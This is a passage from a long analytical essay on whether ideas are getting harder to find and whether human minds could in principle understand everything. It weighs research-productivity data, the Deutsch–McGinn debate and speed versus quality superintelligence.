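| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| American farming, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 6 times |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% | 6.4 or 3.8 | 84 or 14 times |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% | 1.8 or −1.7 | 3.5 or 0.3 times |

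Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but β is much lower for chips. Chips improved so quickly that they went through more than 20 doublings, each of which made further progress only slightly harder. Cotton is an exception, since research became more productive by one of the two measures.

Progress in medicines is harder to assess because, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, a count of drug approvals treats major and minor advances as equal. Research effort on new drugs grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

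### What counts as one idea?

All of these results except the one for drugs measure ideas by percentage improvements. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, asks why that should be the benchmark. A 1.5% improvement adds 1.2 bushels to a field that yields 80 and 2.4 to one that yields 160. If researchers add the same number of bushels every year, the percentage improvement shrinks as the yield grows. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity does grow by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage.

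For chips, the change in research productivity depends on whether one counts doublings or transistors. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as many doublings per year at the end as at the beginning, but about 160,000 times as many transistors. Neither figure measures how much more useful the chips became.

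But in some cases the slowdown remains even after changing the unit. In the equation, the absolute gain per year is α*S*^λ × *A*^(1−β). With constant research effort, this gain stays the same if β is 1, grows if β is lower and shrinks if β is higher. The estimates of β for corn and for the whole economy are well above 1, so progress there has become harder by either standard.

### Ideas or growth?

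Another objection is that productivity growth depends on more than ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares research to pressing a car's accelerator. If pressing harder doesn't make the car speed up any faster, the engine may be giving diminishing returns, but the car could also be going uphill.

Fort and colleagues linked American patents to census records of private firms to study separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. From the late 1970s to the mid-2010s, patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half. But the ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on.

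The effect of extra spending also seems to have increased. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.6% more at the end. Patents also remained at least as closely linked to growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the earliest period and 3.7 points faster in the latest. But the part of growth that patents did not explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's inventions.

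The Asterisk essay blames markets. A better seed doesn't raise the average yield if farmers never buy it, and a better firm doesn't do much for the economy if it can't take customers from worse ones. The essay cites research showing that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also says firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, a figure from the first version of Fort's study. But in the 2026 version, breakthroughs per dollar surge with the personal computer and the internet, then fall back to somewhat above their starting level.

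Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the inventions they don't patent may be the ones that are getting harder to find, as Fort and colleagues admit. A steady flow of patents can also be consistent with slowing growth, since a hundred new patents add 10% to a stock of 1,000 but only 1% to a stock of 10,000. Fort and colleagues report that the total stock has been growing faster, which counts against this explanation. But in their breakdown of sales growth at patenting firms, patents account for about 8 percentage points in the first 20 years and 11 in the next 20, while yearly research spending nearly tripled over the whole period. Growth from patents therefore doesn't seem to have kept up with research spending.

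Weak competition is also too small a problem to explain the whole fall in research productivity. Suppose research increased twentyfold while market failures cut growth in half. Research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 40, and fixing the markets would still leave it 20 times lower than before. The number of transistors on a chip also doesn't depend on market share. Fort and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a shortage of ideas is the only cause of the decline, but they don't refute Bloom and colleagues' evidence from particular technologies.

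### The dispute over disruption

In 2023 Michael Park and two colleagues reported that scientific papers and patents had become less "disruptive" over several decades. Their measure depends on how later works cite a paper. Let *F* be the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. The score is

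(*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later works that cite the paper tend not to cite its references. If six later works cite the paper but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the score is 0.4.

If a paper has no recorded references, *B* and *R* are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the reported decline to such papers, many of which do have references that the database failed to record. If references are missing more often for old papers than for new ones, the average score will fall even if science hasn't changed.

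*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding by controlling for works without references. A decline remains, but it is small in the early decades. Papers from 1969 score 0.013 lower than those from 1945, whereas having no references raises a paper's score by 0.69. Without the control, a fall of two percentage points in the share of papers with no recorded references would lower the average score by about as much as the decline from 1945 to 1969.

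Even a large decline in disruption scores would be weak evidence that useful ideas are getting scarce, because a major improvement can get a low score. For example, engineers who double the life of a battery will probably cite the older design. Everyone who builds on their work will probably cite it too, which would lower the new battery's score.

### Steady growth from rare ideas

Growth doesn't have to slow down even if really good ideas are extremely rare. Charles Jones shows why with a model in which researchers combine ingredients into recipes and use only the best one.

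Suppose the chance that a random recipe has a quality above *q* is e^(−*q*). Then about one recipe in 22,000 has a quality above 10, and one in 485 million has a quality above 20. The best quality found rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes tried. If that number grows by a constant percentage each year, the best quality rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero.

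Combinations change this because each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Raising the best quality from 20 to 40 means searching 485 million times as many recipes, but that takes only 58 ingredients instead of 29. The best quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, quality does too.

This result is compatible with falling research productivity. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients per year, the number of ingredients can keep growing by 2% a year only if the number of researchers does too. With a constant number of researchers, quality rises by the same amount each year, which is the case where β is 1. The model also assumes that recipe quality has no maximum.

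### Why research might be yielding less

Ideas may get harder to find because researchers make the easiest improvements in a field first and have to work harder for the rest. This probably happens within many fields, but new fields can start the process again. The surge in breakthrough patents during the computer boom fits this pattern. Fort and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ana Cecilia Fieler and a co-author that links bursts of ideas to new classes of patents. In another study they cite, drug researchers found fewer new functional groups, the parts of a molecule that determine how it reacts, but made up for this by combining known ones.

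Another possibility is that as a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors have become older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Lost working years alone can't explain much of the slowdown, because a researcher who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career. Specialisation may matter more, since researchers who each know a small part of a subject have to spend time coordinating and may miss connections between the parts. A mind that could learn a whole field in a week would avoid most of this burden, but it would still face a shrinking supply of easy discoveries.

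Institutions may also be at fault. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* notes a popular explanation that science has become rigid, with too little real competition between ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention research suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. As research has grown, it may also have attracted people less suited to it, which would lower average output per researcher even if ideas were no harder to find. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whom Fort and colleagues cite, think this effect is temporary and explains part of the decline.

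These causes probably all contribute, in proportions that vary by field. Poor institutions could waste half of a country's research budget, but they are unlikely to explain why progress in chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did. For chips and crops, the most likely main cause seems to be that researchers have already found the easier improvements.

### Why a slowdown cannot reveal a top

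Even if ideas getting harder to find explained the whole decline in research productivity, we still couldn't tell whether technology has a limit. For example, two technologies with constant research effort could both start at level 1 and improve by 2% in the first year. One could follow the square-root rule and have no limit, while the other approaches a ceiling of 2.9, closing about 1% of the remaining gap each year.

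| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 20.02 | 2.90 |

The two never differ by more than 3% in the first hundred years, and ordinary errors in measuring productivity could easily hide a difference that small. The record of research productivity for the American economy is less than a century long.

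Growth could also slow down soon even if technology has no upper limit. Research effort has been growing faster than the population, which can't continue indefinitely unless machines do more of the research. If the number of researchers levels off, the equation predicts that growth will decline towards zero.

Physical limits are much better evidence of a ceiling where they apply. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient. No motor can exceed 100%, so engineers can get at most about 11% more work from the same electricity. Nobody has a comparable figure for technology as a whole.

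## Could a human mind in principle understand anything?

Even if there is always more to invent, people might not be able to understand all of it. A chimpanzee could live next to a chemistry laboratory all its life without learning any chemistry, and some ideas may be as far beyond humans as chemistry is beyond chimpanzees. David Deutsch thinks there are no such ideas, because people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. On his view, a more capable mind could only be faster or have more memory. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that there are things the human mind can't understand however much time it has, just as there are for a chimpanzee's.

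### Deutsch's argument

The argument begins with computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of the other machine. A machine that can do this is called Turing-complete, and it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Engineers could build all of a processor's logic from copies of one simple component, which has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Because both are Turing-complete, a cheap phone can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time.

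Deutsch argues that brains are also Turing-complete. This claim is fairly safe, at least for a brain with help, since anyone with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of Turing's machine. Deutsch accepts that no brain or real computer could run every program, because none has unlimited time and memory. He told Patel that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity", and that people can extend both. If engineers built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

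Deutsch argues that if another mind had specialised hardware that people lack, people could in principle copy it. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part exchanges electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. People could in principle do the same if aliens had an organ for understanding physics. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), a podcast interview, Deutsch said that aliens could have computers that were faster or had more memory than ours, "but that's it". He considers this a claim about physics, which could be false if quantum theory is wrong.

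So far the argument is only about hardware. Deutsch also needs to show something about software, that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. *Book Review*, a summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, explains the idea with number systems. The ancient Greek system could only write numbers up to a certain size. In the system most people use today, a digit's value depends on its position, so ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Another system might be quicker to read, but it couldn't write a whole number that this one can't. Deutsch thinks that minds made a similar jump when they became able to explain things. He concludes that artificial scientists will never use "concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding".

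On this view, other animals don't explain anything. Patel suggested a counterexample, a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, apparently testing a theory that nobody taught it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, and that a program that works on branches might also work on door handles. But the cat can't tell a story about what it did, and he thinks telling a story takes the same creative ability as forming an explanation.

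Deutsch applies a similar standard to machines. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to him in 2025. In the test, a future model called GPT-8 works out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades, and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, so the model's account of its choice matters as much as the physics. That account would also be harder to judge, because a model trained on enough scientists' memoirs could write a plausible one whether or not it was true. Failing the test would be little evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, since almost every human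 would fail it too.

### Are humans general at all?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports his argument that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves.

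Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He added that although people play chess imperfectly, it is impressive that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

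Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people call themselves general only because they define generality by what humans can do. They deny that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess by any objective standard, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. They also doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

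The chess example works against LeCun if the question is what people could do in principle. He attributes human losses to limited speed and memory, which Deutsch says people can extend. With enough paper and many lifetimes, a person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play the same moves. Carlsen and the program would then differ only in degree, although the difference is large enough that the program wins every game.

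The paper's more general argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to this theorem, all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, a program is given three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible strings of four digits. A program that always predicts that the last digit will repeat is right for eight of them, and one that always predicts that it will change is right for the other eight. Every other rule is also right for eight. A program can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and its assumptions happen to favor the more likely ones.

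Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would fall towards zero. This rules out a machine that is good at everything at once, but not one that can learn whichever task comes up next.

The theorem also covers a great many problems that no mind could understand. A rule that assigns yes or no to every string of 20 binary digits covers 1,048,576 strings, so the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules are random lists of answers with no pattern to explain. Humans could master only a tiny fraction of them, and the same is true of any superintelligence. So the theorem is little help in judging whether another mind could explain more than people can. It does show that every learner needs assumptions that suit its world, and people's assumptions might not suit every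 part of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo humans at anything they do and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They give echolocation as an example of an ability that people lack. They would judge such a system by how quickly it learns new skills, which is again a matter of degree. LeCun is mostly right about what people can do in practice, and Hassabis may be right about what they could do with unlimited time, so much of their dispute is about which of these should be called "general".

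### Running a program and understanding it

Being able to run any program doesn't guarantee being able to understand everything. A computer that carries out a billion simple steps a second would take about 17 minutes to answer a question that requires 10¹² steps. A person doing one step a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years. Even someone who lived that long and made no mistakes could get the right answer without knowing why it was right, or even what the question was.

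The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a book of rules for manipulating the symbols. Some of Searle's critics replied that the man, the book and his notes might together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man himself doesn't, and he couldn't communicate in Chinese without the book.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees uses this gap to argue against Deutsch in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay that appears in Confluence. He grants that any process is computable in principle, but says that computing something is different from having an insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that a computer can draw from a few lines of code. To test whether a number *c* belongs to the set, the computer starts with 0 and repeatedly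 squares the result and adds *c*. With *c* = −1, this gives 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on for ever, so −1 is in the set. With *c* = 1, it gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keeps growing, so 1 is not. Rees says that nobody who knew only this rule could picture the shape the way they picture a circle.

That is true, but picturing a shape is only one way of understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many things about the Mandelbrot set, including that it is all one piece, which is far from obvious in a rough drawing. Rees's example shows that computing and understanding are different, but not that the set is beyond human understanding.

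Deutsch treats computation and explanation as two separate kinds of universality. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone rewired its neurons in enough detail. If so, ape brains are already good enough as hardware, and apes lack the program. But nobody would say that apes can therefore understand trigonometry. Similarly, if a human brain could run the program of some superhuman mind, it wouldn't follow that human minds can understand whatever that mind can. The argument from Turing-completeness applies equally to both cases, so the conclusion that a human mind could understand anything depends on the separate claim that its software is universal in explanation.

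There is much less support for that claim. The comparison with number systems is only an analogy. Even a system that can represent every whole number can't represent a half until someone adds fractions or a decimal point. A system is only ever universal for some range of things, and nobody knows the full range of possible explanations. The evolutionary record doesn't offer much evidence of a sudden jump either, since human abilities seem to have grown gradually.

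In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch also argues that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says that people learn by guessing explanations and then criticising them. But two minds could share this method and still differ in what they are able to guess. A scientist who could think only of straight lines could keep testing and rejecting them without finding that a planet moves in an ellipse. Deutsch has not shown that people can think of every possible explanation.

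### Where would universality begin?

If the ability to explain is all or nothing, it should start at some level of intelligence. Suppose everyone with an IQ of 100 has it. A sceptic can ask whether people with an IQ of 90, 80 or 70 have it too. It is hard to believe that, at some score, one more point turns a person with permanent limits into one who could understand anything, while every point after that would only help them understand things faster. If the boundary is blurred instead, a mind more universal than those of the cleverest humans may be possible.

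Patel put a version of this to Deutsch. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans were in the lowest group in a national survey of adult literacy and couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people do have brain damage that limits them, but that if the problem affects 24% of the population, "it's definitely not hardware". He compared people in the lowest group to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch thinks culture matters too. Someone who grew up thinking mainly in terms of pride and fear, as he believes many people did before the Enlightenment, would have to learn much more than a new vocabulary to understand quantum computers.

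Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but it is a weak reply unless someone can say what the trait is. His argument that genes can influence a person's mental software without making it permanent is stronger. Twins tend to get similar scores, but we can't infer from this whether a pair with low scores could learn quantum mechanics if they had 50 years and an excellent teacher.

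Deutsch can also reply that universality need not depend on what IQ tests measure. Two computers can both be Turing-complete even if one is a million times faster. Universality in people could likewise depend on something nearly everyone has, such as language, while IQ scores mostly reflect how easily people learn. The boundary would then lie far below the normal range, and people with an IQ of 80 or 90 would be well above it.

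Deutsch's account makes failure hard to interpret. If someone studies physics for years without understanding it, he can always say that they didn't want to enough or had the wrong background. A fair experiment would need people with very different scores, decades of good teaching and a way to check that they all wanted to learn. Without such evidence, his explanation of human differences is possible, but it seems less likely than a mixture of culture, motivation and real differences between brains.

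### Is a mind with unlimited help still human?

Deutsch's argument allows people to add as much speed and memory as they like, but memory added on paper or hard disks doesn't let a person think about more than a few things at once. People get round this limit by grouping details into larger ideas, as toolmakers do with subgoals. A mathematician, for example, can use a theorem without going through its proof again. This works only if the details can be grouped. In a system of 1,000 parts that all affect one another, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. Someone who checked one pair a second for eight hours a day would finish in under three weeks, but might never understand how the whole system behaves.

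Implants that extended the brain's own working memory could help more than paper does. Patel doubted that this would be easy, but that is a practical problem and doesn't affect Deutsch's claim about what is possible in principle. A deeper difficulty is that if engineers kept adding to a person's brain until the original part did only a millionth of the thinking, and the result understood something new, it would be unclear whether a human had understood it.

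Deutsch would probably say that someone whose mind has been rebuilt is still the same person. Children's minds also change enormously as they grow up, and we don't say that someone else learned algebra in their place. This is a fair point about identity. But if any amount of rebuilding is allowed, "humans can understand anything" means only that people could turn themselves into something that can. Apes could become such a thing too if someone rewired them. Deutsch describes that as creating a person inside an ape's brain, so by his own standard it wouldn't count as an ape learning trigonometry.

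The claim is more interesting if it is about people who gain only speed and storage and still form ideas the way humans do. It is also less certain, because the way they form ideas might limit them.

### Cognitive closure

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks that a monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, and that people can grasp some things that a monkey can't. He sees no reason why the series should end with humans. He writes that "representational power is not all or nothing," but Deutsch believes the opposite.

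McGinn illustrates how closure could work with a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could never think of atoms, because it has never seen one. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would never find out, even though the explanation is ordinary. A mind's inability to grasp a theory doesn't make the theory false or the world magical. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch compares believing in things that only superhumans could explain to believing in the supernatural. McGinn's example is a good answer to this, because monkeys can't understand electrons, yet electrons aren't supernatural.

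McGinn argues that people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains why it has experiences, but he thinks people can't find out what it is. Looking inward tells them about their experiences but not how those depend on the brain, and he thinks studying the brain from outside will never reveal the connection either. He also argues that people couldn't grasp a full theory of how brains produce experiences, because it would tell them what it is like for a bat to find its way by echolocation, and they can't form that concept when they have never had the experience.

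McGinn borrowed part of this picture from Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. Chomsky has suggested that free will may be a mystery. Jerry Fodor, whose work also influenced McGinn, reviewed McGinn's book in the *London Review of Books* under the title "Too hard for our kind of mind". He summed up its thesis as saying that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". Only the second clearly differs from a lack of speed or memory.

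Rees thinks that people might never understand the basic nature of space and time because the mathematics is too hard, and that some insights may have to wait for a "post-human intelligence". He also suggests that it may be impossible for any complicated arrangement of atoms, whether a brain or a machine, to know everything about itself. In his Scientific American column *Is science infinite?*, John Horgan similarly predicts that superintelligent machines would be as baffled by their own existence as people are. A limit that every mind shares could end progress in some subject, but it wouldn't give machines an advantage over people or make a more capable mind different in kind.

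### Pencils, monkeys and quantum mechanics

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found McGinn's thesis embarrassing. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991), a review of McGinn's book, he accepts that some things may always be beyond human understanding, but says people constantly use tools to get past the limits of their "naked brains". He thinks nobody could grasp long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper. He accuses McGinn of declaring consciousness beyond understanding without looking at the new concepts researchers had gained from computer models.

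Dennett also uses Chomsky's linguistics against him. In the lecture *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), Chomsky calls the ordinary use of language "innovative without bounds". Dennett asks why people who can understand endlessly many sentences couldn't understand the ones that best explain free will or consciousness. One answer may be that understanding a sentence's grammar is much easier than understanding what it explains. A ten-year-old can know every word in "mass bends space" without understanding the physics. The endless set of sentences people can understand could also leave out the ones Dennett has in mind, just as the even numbers leave out 3.

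Dennett's best-known reply is that a monkey understands neither electrons nor questions about them, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, by contrast, do understand many questions about consciousness. Dennett challenges McGinn to find a creature that can definitely understand a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn offers no undisputed case except children, who usually come to understand the answers as they grow up.

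This is a strong reply to the claim that consciousness in particular is closed to us, but it is much less reassuring about human limits in general. If minds are not baffled by what is closed to them, people could be closed to a great many things without noticing, and the most important of these might be ideas that no human has ever thought to ask about.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn makes a different mistake, confusing two meanings of "understand". People understand something in the representational sense if they have an accurate theory of it. They understand a theory in the psychological sense if it makes intuitive sense to them. Physicists can calculate how particles behave when, according to quantum mechanics, they are in two places at once, but hardly anyone finds this intuitive. The table shows how people can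 have one kind of understanding without the other.

| Can people find the true theory? | What makes intuitive sense to them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The heart as a pump |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Particles in two places at once |
| No | Only a false theory | Existing theories of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | Not even the true theory, if someone showed it to them | Electrons, for a monkey |

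McGinn's evidence is mostly that consciousness seems baffling, and Dennett counts seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's argument. At most, this shows that the true theory of consciousness wouldn't make intuitive sense. Science has often overcome that obstacle. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill them and that solid objects are mostly empty space. McGinn himself admits that the philosopher John Locke now appears to have been wrong in thinking that the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds.

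For technology, having an accurate theory usually matters more than finding it intuitive. Engineers can use quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips even if they find the theory bizarre. But Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn hasn't shown that some true theories are beyond human reach. The distinction between having a theory and finding it intuitive also gets harder to apply as theories get bigger. A physicist can write the main equation of quantum mechanics on one line and work with it. If a theory filled a million books and only a machine could use it, people would have an accurate account of the world, but it would be odd to say that they understood it in either sense.

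Boudry argues for optimism about tools in *Human intelligence* (The Conversation). People can't see X-rays or feel gravitational waves, but they have built instruments that detect both. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) extend this argument to tools for thinking in *The end of science?*. They argue that people can combine such tools in endlessly many ways, so anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it.

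That is too much to ask, because nobody can survey every possible tool, even if some mysteries really are permanent. An endless supply of combinations also doesn't guarantee that one of them will work. And if the tools include a machine that does the thinking for us, they could "solve" a problem without any person understanding the solution. Deutsch also expects anyone who calls a problem insoluble to explain why, but he admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his own view. He may be right that every explanation of why a problem is insoluble has been bad so far, but people can't evaluate a claim about an idea they are unable to think of.

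### What survives on each side

Deutsch's argument does rule out one kind of superior mind. Unless physics allows an unknown type of computer, no mind could carry out a computation that people with machines could never do, given enough time and memory. People can probably also learn any explanation that someone can break into small enough steps, because they can master each step, name the result and build on it. Much of school mathematics works this way, and it has taken people far beyond what their brains evolved to do.

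His stronger claim, that people can create and understand every possible explanation, is unproven. It depends on the idea that the ability to explain is all or nothing, and the evidence for that is an analogy and a theory of how people learn. McGinn's general point therefore stands. A mind that evolved for one set of tasks could well have blind spots. But neither he nor Rees has identified a truth that only humans are unable to grasp, and Locke's mistake about matter shows that guesses about where the limits are can be wrong.

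An idea's size seems more likely than its type to put it beyond human understanding. People have repeatedly learned to handle strange new types of idea, such as curved space and infinite sets of different sizes, by finding mathematics that fits them. They have no comparable method for an explanation with a million parts that all depend on each other and can't be grouped. Each part might be simple enough for a child to understand, but a person could check every line and still not see why the whole explanation was true. A mind with enough working memory might find the same explanation obvious and useful.

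## When do speed, memory and numbers add up to a difference in kind?

If people can't understand some ideas only because the ideas are too big, a mind with more speed or memory might understand them. But speed alone may not be enough. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weakly" superhuman. He uses "strong superhumanity" for something more than added speed, though he admits that it is hard to say what. He asks whether a dog whose mind ran far faster than normal would ever gain the insight of a human from a thousand years of "doggy living".

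A dog whose mind ran a million times faster than normal would live through a thousand years of experience in under nine hours. It might learn every smell in the house in that time, but it presumably still wouldn't learn long division.

Vinge also says that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. People are faster because they can imagine what would happen, and speeding up a dog wouldn't give it that ability.

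Vinge thinks that a mind of fixed capacity would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A human mind running at a million times normal speed would go through 3,000 years in about 26 hours, so it might soon need more memory too.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom is more optimistic about what speed can do. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his argument that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", because each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind, and a quality superintelligence could design faster computers.

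The dog fails this test because it can't write down what it has learned, let alone design a better brain, and after a thousand years it would be no closer to doing either. Its descendants might evolve into something cleverer, as the ancestors of humans did, but through natural selection rather than design. So Bostrom's argument applies only to minds that can already contribute to building other minds.

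People probably pass the test of indirect reach, since they have invented writing, computers and programs that help to build better programs. But this doesn't settle whether a more capable mind would differ from them in kind, because indirect reach includes results people get by handing over the thinking, which a fair comparison would exclude. If people built a quality superintelligence and it found a cure for ageing, humanity would have the cure, but we still wouldn't know whether any person could have found it.

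To judge when speed, memory and numbers add up to a difference in kind, we need to know what people can do with paper, ordinary software and each other's help. That depends partly on how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger.

### What a million-fold speed-up can do

A person who did one step a second without a break would do about a billion steps in 32 years. A mind a million times as fast would do 10¹⁵ in the same time. The table shows the largest problem each could finish.

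| Steps needed for *n* items | Largest *n* for the person | Largest *n* for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 31,600 | 31.6 million |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ (try every combination) | 29 | 49 |
| *n*! (try every order) | 12 | 17 |

A mind that runs a million times faster can handle a thousand times as many items in the same time if its method takes *n*² steps, because a thousand squared is a million. It can handle only about 20 more items if it has to search every combination, because each item doubles the work and 2²⁰ is about a million. At a million combinations per second, a search over 60 items would take more than 36,000 years.

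A better method can matter more than speed. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 numbered cards, so a mind that tried a million orders a second could take 77,000 years to sort them. A person who compared every pair of cards would make 190 comparisons and, at one a second, finish in just over three minutes. The fast mind would easily beat the person if someone explained the method to it, but a sped-up dog could not learn the method from any explanation.

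Some problems may have no shortcut, and large versions of those would be out of reach for every mind. A quality superintelligence would have its biggest advantage on problems with a shortcut that people are very unlikely to find.

### Work that many minds cannot share

Adding more minds helps less than adding speed when some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days. Any number of people can share 90 days of the work, but the other ten consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. With *N* people, the project takes

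10 + 90 ÷ *N* days

If a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are work that can't be divided among people, ten people need 19 days and a million need just over ten. A single mind a million times as fast as a person needs less than nine seconds, provided it never has to wait. If the project includes a week-long experiment, neither the crowd nor the fast mind can finish in less than a week, and the fast mind could do about 19,000 years of human thinking in that time.

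Unlike a single mind, the members of a group have to communicate with each other. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind should be able to match or outperform a comparable group at any task. It considers one possible exception, that people in a group can bring different knowledge and approaches, but notes that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

In the comments on that post, one reader estimates that the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 while the number of recognised major advances stayed about the same. He blames this on the limited attention scientists can give each other's work. If every researcher writes one paper a year and reads 200, each reads a fifth of what a field of 1,000 researchers produces, but only 0.2% of what a field of 100,000 produces.

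Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replies that researchers had done the easy experiments first. He doubts that science would progress as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. He is probably right that the extra scientists achieve a lot, but as their number grows, it gets harder for any of them to notice that two distant results are related.

Having more people helps most when only one of them has to succeed. If each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 researchers working independently will find it. If each has no chance, adding more researchers doesn't help, just as a million dogs would do no better at long division than one.

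### Notes and working memory

Paper and computers can store far more than a brain can, but people still have to decide which notes to look at. Someone designing a camera would have no reason to look up revolvers unless they already suspected their mechanism might be useful.

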